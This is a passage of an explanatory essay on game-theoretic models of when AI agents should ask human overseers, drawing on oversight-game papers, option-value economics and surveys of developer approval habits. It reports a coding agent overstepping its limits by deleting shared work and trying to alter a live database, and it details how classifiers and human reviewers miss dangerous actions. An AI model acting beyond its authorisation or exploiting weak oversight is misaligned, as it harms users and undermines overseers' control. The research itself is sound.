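Each bracket is 1 if the event inside it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Each step into the future multiplies a reward's weight by γ. The designer only needs to specify which actions are unsafe and how much to penalize asking and overseeing, and doesn't need to know what the agent was originally trained to do.

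A one-step game shows how these incentives work. It uses the penalties from one of Overman and Bayati's experiments, which are 50 for a violation and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. Suppose the proposed action has a 10% chance of causing a violation and a human who oversees always prevents it. Both players then get the following payoff.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −5 | −5.1 |
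| Agent asks | −5.1 | −0.2 |

The game has two pure equilibria. In one, the agent plays and the human trusts, for a payoff of −5. The agent would lose 0.1 by asking instead, because nobody would respond, and the human would lose 0.1 by overseeing instead, because she couldn't stop the agent. In the other equilibrium, the agent asks and the human oversees, for a payoff of −0.2. A player who deviates alone from this equilibrium loses 4.9.

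Neither player is indifferent in either equilibrium, so no tie-breaking rule can choose between them, and the escalation default never applies. Both equilibria also survive small mistakes, as in the stag hunt. This problem is harder than G2 in one respect, because an agent that escalates on its own achieves nothing.

It is easier in another respect, because payoff dominance and risk dominance, which conflict in the stag hunt, select the same equilibrium here. Ask and oversee gives both players a higher payoff, so it is payoff-dominant. It is also risk-dominant, because the product of the players' losses from deviating alone is 4.9 × 4.9 = 24.01, compared with 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for play and trust. The agent does better to ask if it thinks there is more than a 2% chance that the human will oversee.

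The order of moves also matters. If, before choosing whether to oversee or trust, the human could see whether the agent had asked, she would oversee after an ask (a payoff of −0.2 rather than −5.1) and trust otherwise. The agent would foresee this and ask, and that would be the only SPE. An alert that reliably gets the human's attention when the agent asks would have this effect.

Whether asking is better depends on the chance of a violation. If that chance were 0.3%, play and trust would yield −0.15 and ask and oversee −0.2. The two would still be equilibria, but both criteria would favour play and trust. Below 0.2%, play and trust is the only equilibrium, because the agent would rather risk the violation than take the loss from asking, even if the human were overseeing.

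### What Overman and Bayati prove

One of Overman and Bayati's two main theorems is about safe joint policies. A joint policy (a policy for each player) is safe if it never leads to an unsafe action from the starting point. The theorem assumes that the players share the reward above and that at least one safe joint policy exists. Overman and Bayati prove that if the players follow a safe joint policy with the lowest expected cost of asking and overseeing, neither can reduce this cost by switching to another policy that also keeps the pair safe.

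They describe this result as an equilibrium "within the safe set", meaning that the theorem considers only safe policies. In the one-step game, ask and oversee is the only safe pair. Every deviation from it is therefore unsafe, which is why it satisfies the theorem. Play and trust is still an equilibrium of the full game, but the theorem leaves it out. The safe policy may not be an equilibrium of the full game. If the chance of a violation is 0.1%, the agent could gain by playing while the human oversees, since its payoff would be −0.15 instead of −0.2. The theorem still holds because it excludes this deviation as unsafe.

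An appendix replaces the restriction with a large enough penalty. Suppose every joint policy that isn't safe leads to a violation with probability at least η. Then the policies with the highest shared payoff are all safe if

λ > (*c*ₐ + *c*ₒ) / ((1 − γ)η).

In the one-step game γ is 0, and η is 0.1 if the players don't randomise, so any penalty above 2 is enough. But this result covers only the policies with the highest payoff. If the penalty rose from 50 to 5,000, the payoff for play and trust would fall from −5 to −500, but play and trust would still be an equilibrium. A player who deviated alone would still lose 0.1, because neither player can prevent the violation alone.

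The other main theorem is about whether the agent's incentive to act independently can harm the human. It allows the players to have different rewards, but requires the game to be a *Markov potential game*. In such a game, when only one player changes policy, that player's expected payoff changes by exactly as much as Φ, a function of the joint policy that is the same for both players. Each player's payoff is therefore Φ plus an extra term that depends only on the other player's policy. The theorem also assumes that the human's extra term doesn't fall when the agent switches from asking to playing (the *ask-burden assumption*).

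Under these assumptions, if the agent doesn't lose by switching from ask to play at some state, the human doesn't lose either. The proof takes three steps:

1. The human's policy is fixed, so the agent's extra term doesn't change. Any change in the agent's payoff is therefore an equal change in Φ, so Φ doesn't fall.
2. By the ask-burden assumption, the human's extra term doesn't fall.
3. The human's payoff is the sum of Φ and her extra term, so it doesn't fall.

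If the players share the same reward, the assumptions hold automatically and the conclusion is obvious. Overman and Bayati also describe a case with different rewards, in which overseeing always shuts the agent down and asking lowers only the human's reward. Here they must assume that the human values the outcome of the proposed action at least as much as the agent does. This excludes agents that are keener to act than the human would like, though such agents are a common reason for wanting oversight.

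We can't use this theorem to choose between equilibria, because it assumes the human's policy is fixed. Suppose the human chooses to trust in the one-step game. If the agent switches from ask to play, both players' payoffs rise from −5.1 to −5, as the theorem predicts, but they end up in the worse equilibrium.

Overman and Bayati also consider rewards that are only approximately the same. If each player's reward differs from a shared one by at most κ per step, a switch to play that doesn't lower the agent's payoff reduces the human's payoff by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). This limit can be loose. With κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, it is 200, four times the penalty for a violation.

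### Two experiments

Overman and Bayati first tested the game in a 10-by-12 gridworld, a simulated grid where an agent moves from square to square. They trained the agent to reach a goal by the most efficient paths, then put lava in three places along them. The human, also simulated, could recognise danger but didn't know the way to the goal. When the agent asked and the human oversaw, the simulation replaced the agent's move with a random safe one. Each player then learned separately by adjusting its own policy to increase the shared reward, which included the penalties used above and a small penalty for every step.

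At first, both players intervened (by asking or overseeing) at about half of the steps, and about 15% of runs involved a violation. Violations fell to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and by the end the players intervened at 28.2% of steps, mostly near the lava. In a second version, the agent received a penalty of 0.05 for asking and the human received a penalty of 0.5 for overseeing. Violations again fell to zero, but the agent asked at about 40% of steps while the human oversaw at 32%.

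The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant operates tools such as email and payment services. In one, a user asks the assistant to unlock the front door for everyone invited to a party that evening. The assistant may misread the guest list, and the user hasn't said when access should end. Asking and overseeing each lower the payoff by 3, and a mistake at either point lowers it by 40. Overman and Bayati calculate an average payoff of about 21 for players who intervene only at the two risky points, −32 for players who never intervene, and −18 for players who always do.

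Language models with about 30 billion parameters played both the agent and the "human". The researchers trained them on 114 scenarios and tested them on the other 30. After training, the agent asked and the "human" oversaw about 99% of the time or more at risky points, compared with 3.9% and 2.7% of the time, respectively, at safe points. The average payoff in the test scenarios rose from about −20 to 8.4.

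These results show that two separate learners can find the better equilibrium, but the starting conditions favoured it. In potential games, this kind of learning is guaranteed to approach some equilibrium, which could be the worse one. In the one-step game, each player gains by intervening more often whenever the other intervenes more than 2% of the time. The players in the gridworld started by intervening about 50% of the time. The language models were instructed to ask or oversee when an action could be risky, and they started at about 85% at risky points. Neither experiment started with a human who had stopped paying attention.

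The tool-use experiment also provides little evidence about real reviewers. Another language model decided which points in each scenario were risky and how likely mistakes were, and oversight at those points always prevented the violation. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real people to future work. According to the summary of *The Oversight Game* for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, people who are asked too often stop giving useful responses. But in the model, the penalty for each ask is the same however many came before, and the human's decisions don't get worse with repeated asking.

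### When the human doesn't know what an ask means

In the games so far, the agent has no private information about how dangerous its proposal is. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) considers an agent that knows more about the proposal and a human who knows more about her own preferences. A *contextual bandit* is a decision problem in which the physical situation in each round doesn't depend on earlier actions, but the players can learn from round to round.

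In Tong's main example, a warehouse robot proposes to take an item quickly from a high shelf. Doing so is worth 430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is broken. The robot can detect a broken bracket with its sensors, but the operator can't and thinks there is a 30% chance of one. Asking carries a penalty of 100, and overseeing carries none.

Suppose the operator doesn't treat the robot's asking as evidence about the shelf. Her average payoff from the grasp is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would let the robot go ahead if it asked. The robot expects this, so it gains nothing by asking. It carries out the grasp even if the bracket is broken and it knows that the grasp will probably bring down the stack.

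Now suppose the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when the bracket is broken. When it asks, the operator learns that the grasp is worth −840, so she stops it. The robot isn't sure that she minds the hazard, since another kind of operator would want the grasp either way. If it assigns probability *b* to her minding, asking is worthwhile when 840*b* > 100, which means *b* is above about 0.12. In the example *b* is 0.5, and this shared understanding raises the average payoff by 0.3 × (420 − 100) = 96.

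Tong treats the gap between these two cases as the loss caused by a signal that isn't credible. It is also a problem of equilibrium selection, because each pattern of behaviour sustains itself. If the operator would ignore the robot when it asks, it never asks, so she never learns what asking would have meant. Forward induction favours the better equilibrium, because a robot that knows the shelf is sound could only lose by paying 100 to ask. An unexpected question must therefore come from a robot that has found a broken bracket.

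To break exact ties, Tong assumes that an indifferent human trusts and an indifferent agent plays, the opposite of the escalation default. At *b* = 100/840 this makes no difference, because the players share the same payoff. It does matter for an operator who infers nothing from the robot's asking and thinks the chance of a broken bracket is exactly 430/1270, or about 34%. She expects the grasp to be worth 0, so she is indifferent between trusting and overseeing. The robot never asks if she trusts. But if she shuts down any grasp it asks about, it asks whenever the bracket is broken, which raises the average payoff by about 108.

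If the same hazard persists over many rounds, the operator can learn about it from accidents. A grasp with a broken bracket topples the stack or drops the item 90% of the time, and a safe grasp never does either, so one accident convinces her. The robot could also ask, although Tong assumes that she will start responding only in the next round. If *b* exceeds 0.12/γ, which is about 0.13 when γ is 0.9, asking whenever there is a hazard is better than never asking. Tong leaves open whether asking is better than letting her learn from an accident.

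### Several agents and one human

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) extends the off-switch game to two agents. Each agent can choose one of two actions or ask the human to choose for it. The paper calls the game *corrigible*, meaning open to correction, if both agents ask the human in its only Nash equilibrium.

In a simpler version, a defender, such as a program protecting a computer network, faces an adversary, and only the defender can ask the human. The human sees the adversary's move before she advises the defender. The results are similar to those for one machine. If the human always advises correctly, the defender prefers to ask whenever it is unsure which of its own actions is better. If she chooses at random, asking is at best as good as acting without asking. If she always picks the worse action, the defender never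 asks.

Two agents that can both ask a human become more willing to ask as the human becomes more rational, if each agent has a best action whatever the other does but isn't sure which action that is. But if the agents might be in a game where each one's best action depends on the other's, Dable-Heath and colleagues find that an agent may ask more often as the human becomes less rational.

We can see how this happens in one of their games by assuming the agents are sure they are playing it. The table gives the payoffs to (agent 1, agent 2) when neither asks.

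| | Agent 2 chooses X | Agent 2 chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses X | (2, 3) | (3, 2) |
| Agent 1 chooses Y | (4, 1) | (1, 4) |

In every cell, one of the agents would gain by switching, so there is no pure equilibrium. The model then adds the option to ask a human, who is assumed to decide rationally with probability *p*. An agent gets the best payoff still possible for it if she is rational and the worst if she isn't. When *p* is between 1/2 and 1, the agents randomise in equilibrium. Agent 1 asks with probability *p* and otherwise chooses X, while agent 2 asks with probability 2(1 − *p*) and otherwise chooses Y.

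| Chance that the human is rational | Agent 1 asks | Agent 2 asks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 20% |
| 75% | 75% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 80% |

Agent 2 asks more often because it has to keep agent 1 indifferent, not because it finds a less rational human more helpful. In an equilibrium of this kind, each agent's probabilities have to make the *other* agent indifferent between the actions it mixes. If agent 2 chooses Y, agent 1 gains 2(1 − *p*) by choosing X instead of asking. If agent 2 asks, agent 1 gains 2*p* − 1 by asking instead of choosing X. As *p* falls, the first gain grows and the second shrinks, so agent 2 has to ask more often.

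The exact percentages depend on a questionable feature of the model. If agent 1 chooses X and agent 2 asks, a rational human gives each agent a payoff of 3, but the only possible outcomes are (2, 3) and (3, 2), so in reality she would have to favour one agent.

Each agent in this equilibrium is indifferent between asking and acting, so the escalation default applies to both. But if both always ask, agent 2 is no longer indifferent, and they are no longer in equilibrium. Agent 2 gets 1 + 3*p* by asking and could get 2 + 2*p* by choosing Y, which is more whenever the human is less than perfectly rational. At *p* = 0.9, for example, it would get 3.8 instead of 3.7.

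## Arguments for escalating by default, and objections

The escalation default selects a weakly dominated strategy in G2, so a designer who wants it needs reasons from outside equilibrium theory. Nobody seems to have developed a theory of escalation as a way of choosing between equilibria, but work on irreversible investment, liability and the supervision of coding agents suggests five arguments for the default.

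### Helping the human at no cost

The simplest argument takes G2 as its model:

1. At a tie, the agent gets the same payoff whether it acts or escalates.
2. The human may not be indifferent.
3. If the human decides, she can choose what is better for her.
4. So escalating costs the agent nothing and may help the human.

This works in G2 as it stands, but it would fail if acting gave the human more than 3. Once the agent has escalated, she can choose only among the options that remain, and she may have preferred the agent to act without involving her.

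The argument also fails if the designer has given the agent the human's own payoff, because a tie for the agent is then a tie for her too. In Tong's oversight game, for example, the shared reward already includes the costs of asking and reviewing, so if asking and acting are still equal, she gains nothing on average from being asked. If the agent's payoff leaves out the review cost, asking at a tie leaves her worse off than acting. When both options are worth 10 before a review cost of 1, she gets 9 if the agent asks and 10 if it acts.

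An agent's payoff is usually only a rough copy of the human's, so its indifference is weak evidence of what she wants, but this doesn't show that she gains from being asked. Suppose each question takes time worth 1 to her and improves the outcome by 6 in a quarter of all ties. She then gains 0.5 on average. If it improves the outcome in only a tenth of them, she loses 0.4. To tell which case applies, the designer still has to estimate what the agent's payoff omits.

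### Keeping options open

The next argument applies when the agent's action can't be undone. Escalating leaves the human free to choose either way, and she may know more than the agent or learn more before she decides. The agent should therefore break the tie by escalating.

Economists made a similar point about building on wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in the same year, argued that the prospect of learning more makes it better to hold back from irreversible development. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the model with two periods. A planner can develop a tract of land now, or leave it and choose again in the second period, knowing what development is worth. Suppose development yields 1 in the first period and then either 10 or −8 with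 equal probability, while undeveloped land yields 0.

- Developing now is worth 1 + (10 − 8)/2 = 2.
- Leaving the land is worth 1 if she ignores the chance to learn, because she would develop it later for an average of 1.
- Leaving the land is worth 10/2 = 5 if she expects to learn, because she would develop it only in the good case.

The difference between the last two figures, 4, is the *quasi-option value*. If *B* is the uncertain value of development in the second period, it equals

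E[max(*B*, 0)] − max(E[*B*], 0),

which has the same form as the value of waiting in the off-switch game and is never negative. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, replaced uncertain benefits with their averages and so left this value out.

Correct backward induction already includes the value of keeping an option open. Suppose development yields 4 in the first period instead of 1. Developing now is then worth 5, the same as leaving the land undeveloped and learning. The 5 for leaving it undeveloped includes the value of keeping the option open, so a planner who breaks the tie by waiting "to keep her options open" counts that value twice.

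Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives the general condition. Write NPV for the average gain from developing now rather than never. A planner who anticipates learning should develop now only if

NPV > quasi-option value + simple option value,

where the simple option value is what she gains from being able to develop later even if she learns nothing. In the tied case, NPV is 5 and the two option values are 4 and 1. If development yielded 6 in the first period, developing now would be better by 7 to 5, although the quasi-option value would still be 4. So waiting can have a positive option value and still be the wrong choice.

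The argument does work for an agent whose game tree leaves learning out. If development yields 0 in the first period, such a tree gives both choices a value of 1, while the true value of waiting is 5. Whenever learning is all that the tree omits, the true value of waiting exceeds its value in the tree by exactly the quasi-option value, so breaking the tie by waiting can't do harm. But the default doesn't help in the original example, where the incomplete tree gives developing now a value of 2 and waiting a value of 1. The agent sees no tie, although waiting would be better by 3. Adding the learning to the tree corrects both cases.

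According to the OECD, quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Escalation therefore has no quasi-option value if the person consulted knows no more than the agent and can't find out more. Even when all three conditions hold, waiting isn't always right. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for holding back applies more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people strongly prefer to keep their consumption steady over time.

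### Errors behind a tie

An agent may also compute a tie because one of its numbers is wrong. If a mistaken action could do far more harm than an unnecessary question, it seems prudent to ask. Minimax regret formalizes this by choosing the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. Suppose the agent calculates that acting and escalating are each worth 10 to the human. Escalating really is worth 10, because she would use a slower but safe method, but acting might be worth 14, 10 or −90. Escalating could therefore leave her at most 4 worse off than acting, while acting could leave her 100 worse off than escalating, so minimax regret favors escalating.

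| True value of acting | Regret from acting | Regret from escalating |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| −90 | 100 | 0 |

The largest regret is 100 for acting and 4 for escalating, so the agent escalates.

However, the agent's estimate for escalating may also be wrong. If the human might be away, the delay could reduce the value of escalating to −140 while acting is still worth 10. The largest regret from escalating would then be 150, and the agent should act. The comparison depends on which errors we include in the table and ignores how likely they are. An agent that sees a 5% chance that acting yields −90, and otherwise trusts its estimate, should value acting at 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5. It then strictly prefers to escalate and doesn't need the default.

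The argument is stronger when the designer knows that the agent's errors tend in one direction and the agent doesn't. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents with the company's coding agent, which writes code and runs commands. In one, the agent misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of work. In another, it tried to alter a live database. Both actions went beyond what the user had intended. Anthropic built a *classifier*, a second model that judges risky actions before they run, and it missed 17% of 52 real cases of this kind. It usually identified the danger but treated something the user had said earlier as consent.

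If agents tend to overreach in this way, they have probably underestimated the risk of acting when they compute a tie. But a log of misbehaviour would contain few cases in which an agent stopped for no good reason, so we can't use it to tell which error is more common. And an overreaching agent is just as likely to be wrong when acting looks better by 0.01. The argument therefore supports a safety margin more than a rule for exact ties.

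### Authority and responsibility

Another argument for escalating is that the human has the right to decide and is responsible for the result, even if she wouldn't choose better than the agent. The agent needs a reason to decide in her place, and when its payoffs are tied, they don't provide one.

But she may already have supplied the reason by delegating the task. If she tells an agent to tidy her files, she presumably doesn't want it to ask about every pair of equally good folder names. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About 65% wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. An ambiguous instruction can leave an agent indifferent, but the developers' most common wish concerned the stakes, and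 an agent can be indifferent between options whether the stakes are high or low.

Delegating to an agent doesn't remove a person's responsibility. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) notes that people can be liable for selecting or supervising an agent negligently. She therefore has a legitimate interest in being asked, provided she can judge what she is asked about. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), the information she needs may not be in the proposed action, because a harmless-looking step can complete a harmful sequence. If she approves such a step, she takes the blame for an outcome she had no real control over.

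Passing a decision on can also blur who is responsible for it. Hoshino, in *The Price of Over-Delegation*, models developers who split a workflow into stages and pass the work from one AI agent to the next. Each handoff can lose context, add auditing work and make it less clear who answers for the final output. A regulator decides what share of these costs the developers must bear. Hoshino proves that if they bear less than the full cost, they create longer chains than is best for society. Making them bear all of it isn't necessarily best either, since enforcement is costly. The model doesn't cover escalation to a human, but a designer who doesn't pay for reviewers' time similarly has little reason to limit how much of it an agent uses.

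### Predictability

A human who knows that the agent escalates at ties can plan for it, but she could plan equally well for any other fixed rule she knows, such as acting at ties, which is the convention in Tong's model, or following alphabetical order.

A defender of escalation can reply that the human can't observe a tie directly. If the agent acts, she can't tell whether it was indifferent or had a preference, whereas an escalation at least brings the case to her attention. But the agent could act and log the tie, which would give her the same information without interrupting her. The reply is persuasive only if she wouldn't read the log. That may often be so, since only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

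Knowing the agent's rule also doesn't settle G1, where the outcome depends on how the human breaks her own tie.

### Other defaults

Even if an agent shouldn't simply act at a tie, it has alternatives to escalating. Two invented cases show how much delay affects how escalating compares with them. In both, the agent is indifferent among all its options, and the figures are the human's payoffs.

In the first case, delay is harmless. An agent clearing out an archive finds a folder that the human has a 10% chance of still needing. She gains 5 if the agent removes it and she doesn't need it, but loses 100 if she does. In the second case, delay is harmful because a leaking pipe causes 40 of damage an hour until somebody closes a valve. Closing it interrupts the water supply, which is a loss of 5. The human answers each request correctly after an hour, and each request lowers her payoff by 1. If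 nobody tells her about the leak, she discovers it after five hours.

| Default | Archive | Leak |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the folder or close the valve | −5.5 | −5 |
| Escalate and wait | 3.5 | −46 |
| Do nothing | 0 | −205 |
| Take the most reversible action | 4.5 | −5 |
| Toss a coin between acting and doing nothing | −2.75 | −105 |

In the archive example, the most reversible action is to move the folder to a recycle bin for a month. Under the assumption in 4.5, the human restores it if she needs it, but if she doesn't notice in time, the result is the same as deleting it. In the leak example, the agent can close the valve and reopen it later, but nobody can undo the water damage. An agent looking for the most reversible option therefore has to consider what becomes irreversible while it waits.

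The agent could also close the valve and then tell her. Her payoff is then −6, and she can reopen the valve if the agent was wrong. In the leak example, involving the human is harmful only if the agent waits for her answer before acting.

Keeping the status quo means doing nothing in these two cases, but it can require action in others. For example, an agent that keeps a room at its present temperature may have to turn on the heating. Refusing the task resembles doing nothing if nobody notices, and resembles escalation if the human does notice, except that she then has to do the work herself. There is little reason to toss a coin here, since it gives the worst result half the time and there are no rival claimants to treat fairly.

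Anthropic's coding agent uses several defaults in sequence. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent first looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it asks the human. If nobody can answer, the process stops. Stopping is reasonable for most programming tasks, but in a case like the leak it would be the worst choice in the table.

### Do people read what they approve?

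Escalation does well in the archive because the human always decides correctly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which reviewers rarely did. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

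The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers rejected only six that it allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943. Adding human review to the classifier would have raised the detection rate by less than one percentage point.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most permission requests with the classifier. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. But ordinary users approve 97% of requests, up from 93% in the company's earlier account. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which may mean they read plans more closely, or just that plans need changes more often.

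In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The respondents weren't a random sample of developers, and the survey relied on their descriptions of their own habits.

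Some requests are hard to judge even for an attentive reader. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the users had turned off the requests, often to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. (Some reports fall into both groups.) For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most requests in commercial products are a single line containing the raw command.

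In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review. This suggests that people check more when they have something concrete to look at, although careful people may simply be more likely to inspect changes.

An agent shouldn't treat past approvals as evidence of what the human wants. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping reviews when short of time. An agent that learned from these approvals could conclude that the human liked proposals she hadn't read.

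### Why a rational reviewer may stop checking

Even diligent, unbiased reviewers can behave like this. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who can do a task herself or delegate it to an AI system, and who decides how much effort to spend checking the system's work. If she finds an error, she does the task herself. Delegation turns out to be all or nothing in this model, so she works manually, delegates without checking, or delegates and checks. A small change in her abilities or the system's can move her abruptly from one to another.

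Once she has delegated, she starts checking only if

(1 − *p*ₐ) × *G* × *f* > *c*,

where *p*ₐ is the probability that the AI system succeeds, *G* is her average gain from redoing a failed task, *f* is the rate at which the first bit of effort finds errors, and *c* is the cost of that effort. As the system improves, 1 − *p*ₐ falls, so she has less reason to check. The same applies to a human who receives escalated decisions. If the agent's proposals are nearly always good, she may reasonably approve them unread.

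A choice that is reasonable for the worker can be bad for her employer. This can happen when she can't detect the system's errors. With the payoffs from one of Huang and colleagues' examples, she gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure, while her employer gains 14 and loses 12. If she does the task herself, she succeeds 75% of the time, and the effort subtracts 1 from her payoff and 30% of that from her employer's. Her payoff is then 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 1 = 3.5. If the system succeeds 65% of the time, delegating gives her 3.1, so she does the work herself. If it improves to 70%, delegating gives her 3.8, so she delegates. Although the system has improved, the task's success rate falls from 75% to 70%, and her employer's payoff falls from 7.2 to 6.2.

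Huang and colleagues also show how to fit the model to data from a study of clinicians reading chest X-rays. One clinician working alone got every finding right in 44.7% of 38 cases, and the AI system did so in 36.8%. When the clinician worked with the system, the figure was 39.5%, and the work took about a third less time than it did alone. On these figures, the clinician detected only about 9% of the system's failures. Huang and colleagues present this as an illustration rather than a test of their theory.

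A designer could reward checking, which in their model makes more workers check. Without such a reward, Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, expects users who care mainly about output to drift towards accepting whatever the system produces. Each saves effort, but together they lower the standards that everyone relies on, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Hila's account is a theoretical sketch and doesn't measure how common this is.

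### Overloaded reviewers

An unnecessary question can also make the reviewer worse at answering important ones. In *Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity**, a simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until she reaches her capacity *C*, and then becomes less reliable with each request. After ℓ requests, she catches a dangerous action with probability

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)).

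With a capacity of 25, this probability is 60% after 45 requests and reaches its minimum of 20% after 65. Turan applied the model to 125 proposed actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge, and varied how many an automated guard passed to the reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
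|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In Turan's model, escalating everything is never the safest policy. Turan points out that this follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which no one has fitted to real reviewers. Anthropic's testers did become less reliable as sessions went on, but they missed most dangerous commands even at the start, whereas Turan's reviewer makes no errors at first.

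In the model, an escalation that seems free can still increase expected losses. Suppose the reviewer is past her capacity, but her chance of catching a dangerous action has not yet fallen to its minimum, and two dangerous actions that would each cause a loss of 50 are still to come. One more question lowers her chance of catching each of them by two percentage points, which raises the expected loss by 0.02 × 2 × 50 = 2. The agent doesn't include this loss when it calculates that its options are tied, because the loss arises in other decisions.

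### Absent reviewers and mutual deference

If no one is there to answer, an agent that escalates and waits is doing nothing, which may itself cause harm. The escalation default therefore needs a deadline and a second default for when the deadline passes. In the leak, the deadline should be close to zero.

A related problem arises when agents defer to each other. Suppose two agents can each do a job or leave it to the other, and neither sees what the other has chosen. Both get 2 if at least one of them does it and 0 otherwise. An agent that expects the other to do the job is indifferent, so under the rule "when indifferent, defer" it leaves the job to the other. If both agents expect the other to do the job, neither does it, and both get 0.

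Each agent followed the rule correctly but had a false expectation. Without the rule, this game has three pure equilibria, one in which both agents do the job and two in which only one does. The rule removes the first, which is the only one where the job still gets done if either agent fails. It doesn't help the agents choose between the other two.

A human reviewer may approve a request because she assumes the agent has checked it, while the agent proposes it because it assumes she will check it. To prevent this, the designer has to name someone who makes the final decision and can't pass it on.

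### When the default is justified

At a tie, the payoffs the agent knows about are equal, so whether it should escalate depends on what they omit. Let *q* be the probability that the human prevents a bad action, and *G* what she gains by doing so. Let *k* be the probability that she wrongly stops a good action, and *H* the resulting loss. Finally, let *c* be the combined cost of her time, the delay and the attention she takes from other requests. If the agent's payoffs include none of these, escalating at ties is justified on average when

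*qG* − *kH* > *c*.

If they include some of them already, only the rest count.

Suppose 10% of tied actions are bad, each bad one would reduce the human's payoff by 50, she never stops a good one, and *c* is 1. If she catches every bad action, asking prevents an average loss of 5 per request, well above *c*. If she catches 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, it prevents only 0.68, which is less than *c*. She has to catch 20% to break even, so whether escalating by default helps depends on how good the reviewer is. The testers' figure comes from one kind of task and may not apply elsewhere.

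Escalating by default works only if the human can answer before delay does damage, knows or can find out something relevant that the agent doesn't, and sees the likely consequences of the action rather than just a command. Ties must also be rare enough that she keeps reading the requests. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly recommends matching the level of oversight to the task. In high-stakes work, close monitoring can be so expensive that it is cheaper to give the whole task to a person.

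An agent that can estimate *q*, *G*, *k*, *H* and *c* in each case should include them in its payoffs, which would usually remove the tie. The default is most useful when the designer has good evidence that asking helps on average but can't give the agent the figures for each case.

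## Near-ties, cost thresholds and how language models escalate

An agent that has to estimate its payoffs will almost never compute an exact tie, so in practice the escalation default also needs to cover cases where acting looks better by less than a stated margin. The right margin depends on how much is lost by escalating unnecessarily and on how wrong the estimates tend to be.

### The threshold rule

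Suppose an agent has chosen an answer that is right with probability *p*. If it acts on a wrong answer, the error costs *w*. If it escalates, the human decides correctly, but her review costs *c*, which is less than *w*. Acting therefore costs (1 − *p*)*w* on average, and the agent should escalate when

*c* < (1 − *p*)*w*, that is, when *p* < 1 − *c*/*w*.

If *c* is 1 and *w* is 4, the threshold is 0.75. When *p* is 0.7, acting costs 1.2 on average, and when *p* is 0.8, it costs 0.8. At 0.75, acting and escalating tie at an average cost of 1. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that no other threshold gives as low an average cost if the agent's estimates of *p* are correct.

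The rule is much older than language models. C. K. Chow worked it out by 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed the system knew the relevant probabilities, and that the rule performs poorly when estimates of them are far off. In later research on *learning to defer*, the system passes rejected inputs to an expert, and learns when to do so at the same time as it learns to make predictions.

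Authors break ties at the threshold differently. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the system rejects at a tie, whereas DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's agent acts. If *c* and *w* include everything that matters, both conventions have the same average cost.

The threshold is lower if the reviewer makes mistakes. If she is right with probability *q*, the expected loss from escalating is *c* + (1 − *q*)*w*, and the threshold becomes *q* − *c*/*w*. For *q* = 0.9, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.65.

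### What a margin costs

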